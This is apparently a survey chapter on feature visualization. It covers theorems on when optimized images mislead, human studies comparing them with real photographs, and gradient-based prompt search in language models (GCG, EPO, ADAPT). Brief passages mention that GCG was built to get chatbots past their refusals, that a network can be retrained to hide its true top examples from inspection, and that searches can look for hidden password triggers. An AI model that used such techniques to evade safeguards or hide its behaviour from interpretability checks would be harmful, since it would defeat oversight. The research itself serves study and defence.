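This particular failure depends on the limits. If we instead fix the overall length of the input at 1, the best input is (1, 0) for the first function and (0, −1) for the second, and each points exactly along the function's weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the optimization could have a similar effect. A prior can therefore make the optimum more informative for a simple enough function, as well as making an image easier to recognize.

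### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems rule out a guarantee that visualizations are reliable, but they don't show that visualizations usually mislead. Each function that a person reads correctly has a counterpart that they would read wrongly, though training might rarely produce it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily find, and that there are many more like them. They acknowledge that how often such counterexamples occur may depend on the training data, and that settling the question would require knowing which functions training tends to find, which they leave as an open problem.

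Some evidence suggests that visualizations are more informative about trained units than they would be in the worst case. People who see a unit's visualizations can predict better than chance which of two photographs activates it more. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorems, because someone who does well on one function must do badly on its counterpart, and currently can't know which one they are looking at. But if training produced the first function nine times out of ten, that person would still be right most of the time. The theorems don't establish how often training produces each function.

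A fair criticism of the theorems in their general form is that they count an error on any possible input, including images that nobody would ever show the network. But the example with f₁ and f₂ doesn't depend on one odd input, since their values differ by 0.5 on average across the whole interval. For a real unit, it matters whether such differences occur among ordinary photographs or only in noise, and the proof doesn't show which.

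The theory predicts that, in real networks, units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units by starting from strongly activating photographs and measuring how sharply the gradient turned as the optimizer changed them to increase activation. A smaller turn over the first few steps was associated with better human predictions (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score). But a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was essentially unrelated to interpretability. They call the evidence very preliminary.

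The theorems also apply to peaks, and not to everything that one could learn by generating images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* samples from a whole distribution q(x) instead, and rearranging its formula gives

f(x) = (log q(x) − log p(x) + log Z) / β,

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, and β and Z are constants. Someone who knew p and q completely could therefore recover f, up to a constant, on every natural image. In practice a person sees a handful of samples and has no exact values for p or q, so no guarantee follows. But samples at several activation levels do provide information about the slope as well as the peak, which is just what distinguishes x from x²⁰.

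### Using visualizations with other evidence

In the method's defense, its developers never meant it to be used alone. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues agree, and advise researchers to use visualizations to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, to run the layer-by-layer check on any new method, and to look at dataset examples.

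Top dataset examples pass the check automatically because they are real photographs. But they too are selected for producing the strongest responses, and the theorems extend to them. Two simple functions can share the same five or ten strongest inputs and still behave very differently on others nearby. Top examples can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained a classifier so that other photographs replaced the original top examples throughout one layer, reducing its accuracy by less than half a percent. Agreement between a network's visualizations and its top examples doesn't prove anything if the person who built the network wants to hide something.

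For an untampered network, the most useful additions are measurements away from the peak. A single measurement at x = 0.9 distinguishes x from x²⁰. For an image unit, this means recording its activation on ordinary photographs with and without the supposed concept, including photographs that activate it weakly or moderately.

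## Do optimized inputs tell people more than real examples do?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Since 2020, researchers have used such predictions to compare optimized images with the photographs that activate a unit most. Optimized images help people make these predictions, but photographs have helped as much or more.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as people's accuracy with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

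### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments on hidden units, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten people saw reference images that activated a GoogLeNet unit very strongly or very weakly, which were either ImageNet photographs or images optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and guessed which one activated the unit strongly.

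People were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than guessing, which would give 50%, so optimized images raised accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points and photographs by roughly 40. People were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster than with optimized images.

A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. In the first experiment, choosing units that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference.

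This task may favour photographs, because people can match them to the new pictures by general appearance. If the reference photographs all show dogs on grass, choosing another picture of a dog on grass will usually be right, whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or grass. Optimized images are supposed to separate these possibilities, which this task hardly tests.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a picture

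Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people could predict how covering part of an image affects a unit's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's ear, and not to the ball beside it, should choose the copy that leaves the ear visible.

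Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions. Their accuracy was about 67% with optimized images and 60% with no reference images, a gain of only 7 points. Workers did about as well with photographs, or with a mixture of photographs and optimized images, as with optimized images alone. The two lead researchers did only slightly better than the crowd workers. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have given 63% accuracy.

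The experiment therefore found no sign that optimized images show people what causes a unit's response better than real examples do. But the task may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest advantage. In the fifth condition, people saw photographs blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most to the unit. Even these photographs, which nearly reveal the answer, didn't noticeably improve accuracy.

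### Larger networks and newer methods

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again used the task of choosing between two photographs, but in a much larger experiment that covered 767 units from nine image networks and more than 1,900 people. People chose correctly around 80% of the time when given photographs as examples, and optimized images were less helpful for every network. Newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Optimized images helped more for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks than for its ordinary version, but photographs still helped considerably more.

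The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with slightly less extreme ones, at the 99th percentile of activation for the strong picture. Accuracy fell almost to chance with optimized images and also dropped sharply with photographs, so people had learned little about a unit's more moderate responses from seeing its strongest inputs.

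All these experiments used optimized images made with variants of the 2017 method, which its developers had tuned mainly on GoogLeNet. Newer methods do better on similar tasks. Fel and colleagues repeated the task with covered squares to test their method MACO, which fixes the strength of each wave in an image. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) analyses the answers of 174 participants and reports that people who saw MACO images had significantly higher odds of choosing correctly than people who saw images from the older method. None of the four groups saw photographs, so the result doesn't show whether MACO images help people as much as photographs do.

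Görgün and colleagues used a similar choice task to test VITAL, their method that matches the activations of real images, and VITAL did better than the other visualization methods. They also asked 58 people to describe class images in their own words, without telling them the class. A text-comparison model scored the descriptions of VITAL images as closer to the true class name, with a median score more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. In another part of the study, people rated how well a neuron's optimized images matched the real image patches that activate it most. VITAL also scored well on this, but partly because it uses such patches as references.

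These comparisons show that the newer images are easier to recognize than the old ones, and probably more useful. Finding out whether they are also more useful than photographs would require including photographs in the same test.

Evidence from medicine suggests that even experts can find optimized images hard to read. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to sort tissue images into nine classes. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for real scans but only 0.31 for images optimized to maximize a class score. If the pathologists used all nine classes equally often, two of them would have agreed on about 78% of the scans and 39% of the optimized images.

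Agreement was higher, at 0.58, on images optimized to match the average activation of a group of similar scans. This suggests that matching an average activation can produce a more readable image than maximizing activation. But the two kinds of image also came from different layers, so the objective may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Most of a unit's work happens below its maximum

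The sharp drop at the 99th percentile matters because ordinary inputs rarely reach a unit's maximum. Suppose a neuron's effect on the output is proportional to its activation. Among 1,000 photographs, its activation is 10 on two, 3 on 200, and zero on the rest. The two photographs with the highest activation contribute 20 to the neuron's total effect, while the 200 with weaker activation contribute 600. An explanation based on the top two would cover about 3% of the total effect.

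Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect in ResNet-50 comes from the pictures that activate it most. They switched off one neuron at a time and recorded how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each ImageNet validation picture. On average, the 0.2% of pictures that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

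A strongly activating picture still matters more than a typical one, and in the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, extreme activations accounted for most of a neuron's influence. Oikarinen and Weng's result may differ because of the kind of network they studied or how they measured influence. They add up the size of every change, whether it helps or hurts the network, so many tiny changes can make up a large share of the total.

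Weaker activations can also have a different meaning than strong ones. One ResNet-50 neuron activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. An optimizer would probably produce an image of snow with nothing to suggest dogs.

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For a neuron like this one, the predicted activation might be

s(x) = 5·P(snow | x) + 2·P(dog | x),

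where each P is the probability that a person would see the concept in picture x. A ski slope scores 5 and a dog indoors scores 2. The highest possible score, 7, goes to a dog in the snow. Someone who saw only that picture might conclude that the neuron detects huskies, although neither part of the formula requires the snow and the dog to appear together.

### Real examples can mislead too

A direction's top dataset examples can look consistent even when it doesn't represent a concept. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in the language model BERT, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. Among questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

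To see how common this was, two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they found one in 82% of the sets that scored highest along a random direction. On average, a single neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four text collections.

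As a simplified example, suppose each sentence is a point in two dimensions and its score is its first coordinate. Sentences about songs lie around (0, 5) in one collection, and sentences about battles lie around (0, −5) in another. The highest-scoring sentences might be near (2, 5) in the first collection and (2, −5) in the second. The first group would be about songs and the second about battles because sentences with similar subjects lie close together, but the score doesn't measure either subject.

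Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. In most of the experiments with people, however, both the reference photographs and the test photographs came from ImageNet, so the photographs may have succeeded partly because of patterns specific to that dataset. An optimized input does depend on the prior, but it doesn't depend on a single dataset in the same way, so it could reveal that an interpretation such as "song titles" is too narrow.

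### Finding what can change

Optimizing a diverse set of images for each unit can reveal several things that activate it strongly. But the experiment with covered squares used nine diverse optimized images per unit, and they were no more useful than photographs. All nine were also optimized for a high score, so they could easily fail to show a weaker response, such as the one to dogs.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead search for images that are as different as possible from a reference image while activating the unit about as much. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS), has two objectives:

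- make the distance from the reference image as large as possible, measured in pixels or in the activations of a chosen layer;
- make the change in the unit's activation as small as possible.

Suppose image A is at a distance of 50 and changes the activation by 0.5, image B is at 200 and changes it by 3, and image C is at 150 and changes it by 5. SnS ranks B above C because B is farther away and changes the activation less. A changes the activation less than B, but B is farther away, so both are useful. SnS doesn't need gradients. It makes a batch of images with a generator, scores them, and uses the best to choose the next batch.

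For 77 output units of an attack-resistant ResNet-50, the images were further from their references than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. The units' activation fell by an average of 34%, so the search preserved the response only approximately. When distance was measured in pixels, the search mainly changed brightness and contrast. It changed texture and colour when distance was measured in a middle layer, and the viewpoint or the number of objects when it was measured in a deep layer.

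Such images can correct an interpretation that is too specific. If a "cup" unit still responds when a cup's colour changes, the original colour isn't essential. However, several features can change at once, and one change may offset another. For example, a cup that loses its handle might score the same because its rim has become clearer. The search is also limited to images the generator can produce.

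Tausani and colleagues then asked 25 people to sort images into 12 categories. For the attack-resistant network, people recognized maximally activating images about as well as photographs, which suggests that the network represents objects much as people do. But they recognized SnS images less well when the search had maximized distance in deeper layers. For an ordinary network, the trend was the opposite. Judging the resistant network by its maximally activating images alone would make it seem more human-like than it is.

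### Separating features that occur together

Photographs can't show whether two features are separable if they always appear together. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, addressed this by optimizing for chosen combinations of two neurons. Let y be the pair of activations and h the target combination, written as a vector of length 1. The optimizer maximizes

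C = (y·h) · cos(y, h)⁴,

which rewards both a strong activation and the right balance between the neurons.

For example, the target (1, 0) represents the first neuron being active without the second. An image with activations (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with this target but a cosine of only 0.71, so C is 0.75. An image with activations (2, 0) scores higher, with a C of 2, even though it activates the first neuron less. If the optimizer can find such an image, the network can represent one feature without the other, even if that rarely happens in photographs.

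Hamblin and colleagues tried 60 combinations for each pair of neurons in GoogLeNet, with five random starts each. One pair responded to stripes in opposite orientations. These two neurons were rarely active together in photographs, and the optimizer had great difficulty activating both. Other pairs were also rarely active together in photographs, but the optimizer easily activated both neurons. Those pairs were rarely active together because the things they respond to rarely occur together in the world, not because of a limit of the network.

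A list of top photographs can't provide this information. Failure to find an image is harder to interpret than success, though, because the optimizer may have missed one that exists. The number of neuron pairs also grows quickly with layer size. A layer with 500 neurons has 124,750 pairs.

### Raising and lowering a feature

Another approach is to change the feature itself and see what happens to the picture. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, do this for SAE latents without optimizing an image at all. They start with a photograph and divide it into patches, each with its own activation h. If a latent has the value z in a patch and its decoder vector is w, they replace h with

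h′ = h + (γ − 1)·z·w.

Setting γ to 0 removes the latent's contribution, and setting it to 4 quadruples it. A separately trained network then turns the changed activations back into a picture. For one latent, the top photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with a latent for birds in flight or birds with prominent tails. Raising the latent turned the tail white, which supported the colour interpretation.

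To test such explanations, Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, two new photographs and evidence about a latent, and had it choose the photograph that activated the latent more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the latent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a dataset of bird species and for ImageNet, using latents from two image networks.

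| Evidence | Birds, DINOv3 | Birds, SigLIP 2 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 66.3 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2 | 63.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| Top and bottom examples | 73.0 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 73.5 |
| All three | 74.8 | 69.2 | 76.2 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the top-activating photographs improved accuracy on birds by 1.9 and 2.8 points. On ImageNet, it helped slightly with one network and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points with the other. Adding photographs that hardly activated the latent helped more in every case and requires no image generation. Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy slightly further, except for DINOv3 on ImageNet. Reconstructions seem most useful for fine distinctions that photographs leave unclear, such as the colour of a tail.

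These percentages aren't comparable with those from the experiments on people, because the judge was a model and the pairs were deliberately similar. When Gu and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the image network, the latent's value had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. This may be partly because they change the picture along the latent's decoder vector, while the latent's value depends on its encoder vector. A picture meant to show more of a feature can therefore contain less of it, at least by the SAE's measure.

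## Why is it harder to optimize text than images?

Gradient ascent can turn one image into another through thousands of tiny changes, because every image along the way is a valid input. Text has no such intermediate steps. A pixel can fade from green to red, but as Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?*, nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Later layers work on these vectors, so a program can compute a gradient for them, but only a few points in this space correspond to tokens. Suppose "cat" has the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1). A small step from "cat" towards "dog" leads to (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't correspond to any token, and the nearest token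 is still "cat".

Trying every text isn't possible either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶, prompts of 12 tokens. Replacing one token in a given prompt can produce only about 600,000 of these. The web page *Language Model Features* describes testing every single-token input to the smallest GPT-2 model in about two seconds. At that speed, testing every two-token input would take about 28 hours, and every three-token input about 160 years.

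### Optimizing the embeddings

The simplest approach is to optimize the embeddings without constraints, then replace each one with the nearest token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried this in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. The optimized embeddings were far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the closest one. After conversion to real words, they activated the neurons less than phrases from an ordinary text collection did.

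In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) measured how much activation is lost when the input must be a word. They optimized an unconstrained input for each of 924 neurons in the language model BERT, then tried every word in the vocabulary. The optimized inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best words produced 1.28, or about 3% as much. For 99.7% of the neurons, the word closest to the optimized input was not the word that produced the highest activation.

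Baeumel and colleagues argue that a word can't faithfully represent a neuron if it activates the neuron far less than an optimized vector can. But BERT never receives these optimized vectors when it reads text, so most of the extra activation they produce is probably irrelevant to explaining its ordinary behaviour, much like the noise in an image optimized without constraints.

*Language Model Features* compares optimized embeddings with the results of its complete search. For four neurons in GPT-2, the best single tokens were "Pwr", "Claud", "Peb" and "View", but optimizing the embeddings gave "for", "im", "G" and "$". In a Llama model, the method returned "called" five times for one neuron. It returned the same text for an untrained copy of the model, so that result can't show anything the model learned in training.

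Staying close to real embeddings doesn't necessarily help. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025) optimized 4,800 embeddings to represent visual concepts in models that combine text and images. They found that very small changes to any prompt's embeddings could make the models treat it as a different concept, much like an adversarial attack.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) takes another approach, converting to tokens at every step. It lets an embedding move freely but computes each gradient at the nearest token, so every gradient comes from a real input. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and the embedding starts at 0 and moves toward 1 by 0.1 per step. The nearest token changes only once the embedding passes 0.5, so small steps can add up to a change of token. However, the gradient at one token may poorly predict what happens at another.

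### Mixing tokens

Poerner and colleagues had more success with mixtures of tokens. Each position in the text starts as a weighted average of every embedding in the vocabulary, and the optimizer changes the weights. To keep the weights positive and make them add up to 1, the method uses the softmax function,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where zᵢ is a number the optimizer can change for token i, and τ is the temperature. If three tokens have z values of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1. At τ = 0.25, the first token has a weight of 0.98. The method, called Gumbel-softmax, also adds random noise to the z values and gradually lowers the temperature until one token has nearly all the weight.

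Poerner and colleagues tested this method on 160 neurons in a small model trained on image captions. Optimization generally found inputs that activated the neurons more strongly than those found by searching the captions. For a neuron linked to the word "umbrella", the best phrase in the captions was "a woman sitting under an", with an activation of 13.28. The optimized phrase, "campbell lawn raincoat under an", reached 17.54.

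The same method was unreliable on BERT, a larger and more complex model. Bäuerle and Wexler started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, but the optimized sentences often activated it less. In one run, the best token was "hands", but its weight fell so low early on that the optimizer couldn't return to it as the temperature dropped. In another case, "for" activated a neuron strongly but the tokens closest to it did not. This makes "for" hard to find by gradient ascent, which works best when the score rises gradually toward a peak.

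Bäuerle and Wexler had more success recovering a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. Baeumel and colleagues also got vectors that seemed close to real words when they optimized for 250 to 450 neurons at once. One likely reason is that many inputs can strongly activate a single neuron, while far fewer can produce the right values in hundreds of neurons. Adding more neurons to the target doesn't help someone who wants to study a single direction.

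Mixtures of tokens may work better for simpler tasks. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) uses a mixture to find a single-token label for a feature, instead of an input that activates the feature. The method found understandable labels for features that detect animals, Chinese text and numbers.

### Swapping one token for another

Most later methods use real tokens throughout and rely on the gradient only to choose which replacements to try. The idea comes from HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the current token's embedding, e_old. Replacing that token with one whose embedding is e_new should change the score by about

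(e_new − e_old)·g.

If the gradient at "cat" is (0.2, 0.5), switching to "dog" should raise the score by (−1, 1)·(0.2, 0.5) = 0.3. A third token with the embedding (−1, −1) should lower the score by 0.9, so "dog" is the better candidate. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, one gradient calculation estimates the effect of every swap, so the model doesn't have to process each new text separately.

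The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from one token to the other. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that such estimates are most accurate close to the starting point, but another token may be far away. In a study of attacks on text-retrieval systems, *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. This is much better than chance, but the top-ranked swap still needs to be tested before it is accepted.

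Newer methods therefore test a shortlist. *AutoPrompt* (2020) selects the tokens with the highest estimates and tests them. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023) makes a shortlist for every position, tests random swaps from these lists and keeps the best one. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes these methods as one line of development, differing mainly in how they choose the tokens to swap. *GlitchMiner* limits its search to nearby tokens, where the estimates should be more accurate, so it has to test fewer.

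GCG was designed to find prompts that make chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse, but it can also find prompts that score higher on a concept direction. The resulting prompts are usually gibberish, mixing languages, punctuation and word fragments.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) introduced in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adds a prior to GCG. It looks for the prompt t that maximizes

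f(t) − λ·H(t),

where f(t) is the score and H(t) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. To compute H(t), a language model estimates the probability of each token given the tokens before it, and the method averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Lower values mean more fluent text. In an ordinary text collection, 12-token passages had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and Thompson and colleagues consider anything below 6 reasonably normal.

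If p(t) is the probability of the whole prompt and n is its number of tokens, then H(t) = −log p(t)/n. Maximizing the EPO objective is therefore the same as maximizing α·f(t) + log p(t) with α = n/λ, which is the formula for image priors. Language models have an advantage here because they can compute the probability of a text directly.

As with images, the choice of λ can determine which prompt scores highest. The table compares three prompts that Thompson and colleagues found for one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B.

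| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.4 | Total, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" | 4.95 | 4.44 | 4.51 | 3.18 | 0.51 |
| "TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un" | 6.00 | 6.46 | 5.35 | 3.41 | −0.46 |
| "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" | 6.78 | 9.59 | 5.82 | 2.95 | −2.81 |

The least fluent prompt scores best at λ = 0.1, the middle one at λ = 0.4 and the most fluent one at λ = 1. No single value of λ suits every neuron, so EPO uses several at once. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, it works as follows.

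1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens. Use eight values of λ, ranging from 0.1 to 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient and shortlist 512 replacement tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts and keep the best one for each value of λ. The same prompt can win more than once.
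5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, choose a random λ, keep only the best prompt for that value and rebuild the population from it.

The restarts in step 5 are meant to help the search escape prompts that no single swap can improve. They make the results worse at first, but within about ten rounds the prompts are typically much better at every level of fluency. A full run tests 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

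Even so, the outcome depends heavily on chance. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, and the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran the search once might have concluded that no fluent text activates this neuron.

Low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee readable text either. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) found that very low values often come from repeating the same word. *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (Shabalin, Tan et al., 2024) found that many of its prompts began with odd fragments such as "increa" and "maneu". The model assigned these fragments a high probability at the start of a text, so the penalty favoured them. Adding the usual opening of a chat before each prompt helped.

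Starting from natural text can also help. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that steer a model away from traits such as sycophancy. Starting from a phrase such as "Please answer honestly" gave more fluent prompts than starting from random tokens, without much loss of effect. However, the phrase is already related to the concept, so related words in the result are weaker evidence of what the direction represents.

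### Adding suggestions from a language model

Graham and colleagues developed two versions of EPO that can change many tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives the current prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and adds the variations it writes to the population. EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides. Every 15 rounds, this version keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the target most, along with a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest. In a 20-token prompt, this replaces about 11 tokens at once.

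Graham and colleagues compared the methods on about 100 SAE latents, counting only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting found a stronger prompt than EPO for 60% of the latents and a weaker one for 37%. EPO-Assist did better than EPO for 57% and worse for 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. These results come from optimizing the highest activation anywhere in the text. When they optimized the average activation over the whole text instead, GCG did better than all three versions of EPO on most latents.

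A language model's suggestions can also add details that have little to do with the latent, just as an image generator can. Later swaps might keep these details because they make the text more fluent.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) uses the studied model itself to suggest tokens. It builds its first prompts by starting with single tokens, adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeping the most promising results. It then improves these prompts over 25 rounds, choosing at random between GCG's swaps and tokens that the model predicts. The prompts are divided into three groups, and a prompt can't replace one from another group, so a single early success can't displace all the others. The fluency penalty starts low and increases during the search.

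On 486 SAE latents in the language model Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT's prompts produced higher activations than GCG's for 70.4% of latents, EPO's for 78.6%, and those of a gradient-free search that used only the model's predictions for 84.0%. GCG tended to do better than the gradient-free search in early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which supports combining gradients with the model's predictions.

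In this comparison, GCG did better than EPO on 63.2% of the latents, whereas in the main *ContextBench* comparison EPO did better on 92.4%. The results probably differ mainly because *ContextBench* excluded text that wasn't fluent enough, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also ran EPO for only 50 rounds instead of 300, and compared its closely related prompts with the best of six independent GCG searches.

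### How reliable are the gradients and starting points?

Cardoso and colleagues also tested how well the gradient ranks possible swaps. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 latents and tried new swaps from the 1,024 tokens the gradient ranked highest. Swaps that improved the score were almost as common near the bottom of this shortlist as near the top, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

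The gradient is still useful for making the shortlist. When they chose tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those that improved the score tended to have a higher gradient ranking. But they also found many improvements among tokens with high probability under the model but a low gradient ranking. The lowest-ranked of these improvements were mostly punctuation and formatting, so a search that relies only on the gradient may systematically miss them.

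They also tested how much the starting prompt matters on 50 latents from the last three layers, most of them difficult for GCG. They ran GCG three times from a prompt written by a language model and three times from a prompt of random tokens. Starting from the language model's prompt led to higher activations in 62% of the comparisons. However, they chose these two prompts for having given the best and worst results earlier, so the test doesn't show that every natural starting prompt has this advantage.

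Results also varied between runs from the same starting prompt, even though these runs differed only in their random choices of swaps. The median difference between the best and worst of three runs was 0.20 times the highest activation in the dataset. If a latent reaches 50 on real text, a typical difference would be 10. Even a good starting prompt therefore needs several attempts.

Cardoso and colleagues tried four strengths of fluency penalty with GCG and found that stronger penalties lowered the activations, even though a penalty might have helped by steering the search away from gibberish that no single swap could improve. A moderate penalty also didn't make the prompts noticeably easier for people to interpret. A penalty that increases late in the search, as in ADAPT, might still help, because by then the search may already have found a strong pattern.

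### Patterns that need two tokens at once

More attempts may not help if the score rises only when two tokens change together. Suppose a latent responds to "New York" but not to either word alone. "Old London", "New London" and "Old York" all score 0, while "New York" scores 5. If a method starts from "Old London" and changes one token at a time, getting one word right doesn't raise the score, so there is no basis for keeping that word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying pairs at random would mean choosing among 50,000², or 2.5 billion, possibilities.

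The search is much easier if one correct word raises the score slightly on its own. If "New London" scored 1, the method could keep "New" and then search 50,000 tokens for the second word. The number of tokens in a pattern therefore matters less than whether each correct token raises the score.

The gradient may not help with the first token. An inactive latent stays at zero under small changes, so its gradient is zero. When Shabalin and colleagues optimized two latents at once, they added a constant to each latent's value before setting negative values to zero, so that a latent slightly below zero would still have a gradient. But that gradient may not point towards either of the right tokens, because it describes the effect of small changes, not the effect of having both tokens together.

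A fluency penalty can make the problem worse. Suppose a model divides "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and "giraffe" into "gir" and "affe". Changing one token at a time turns "zebra" into "girra" or "zebaffe", which are both much less fluent. EPO may reject both, even if "giraffe" would be more fluent than "zebra" and activate the latent more. Thompson and colleagues say their method is particularly weak on words made of two tokens.

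Changing several tokens at once avoids these poor intermediate steps. Shabalin and colleagues sometimes replace more than one token in a round, and LLaDA can rewrite a whole phrase. These methods are most likely to find pairs that often occur together, such as "New York", and much less likely to find arbitrary pairs, such as "lamp Thursday", because a language model would rarely generate them. Hidden passwords can be just as arbitrary. In tests by Graham and colleagues, EPO sometimes found one-token passwords but never a complete longer one.

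## What have optimized prompts revealed about directions in language models?

One of the clearest results comes from a neuron in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B, on which Thompson and colleagues ran their search method, EPO, 60 times. Almost every prompt that raised the neuron's activation above 5 contained a phrase for introducing an example.

| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
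| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example," | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The neuron also responds to "i.e.", "eg", the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Thompson and colleagues accept that top dataset examples would have revealed much of this. But someone might have to search a very large collection of text to find "exmaple", and would be unlikely to find "EX'd example" at all.

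They suspect that the neuron responds to several phrases, and more strongly when a prompt combines them, as in "ie example, if". The table gives only mixed support for this. A prompt with the simpler "so for example" scored higher than one with "ie example, if" at about the same fluency, though the rest of the prompt also differed. A better test would keep the other words fixed and remove one phrase at a time.

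Many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron, but only up to about 5. The name "example neuron" therefore mainly describes its strongest responses.

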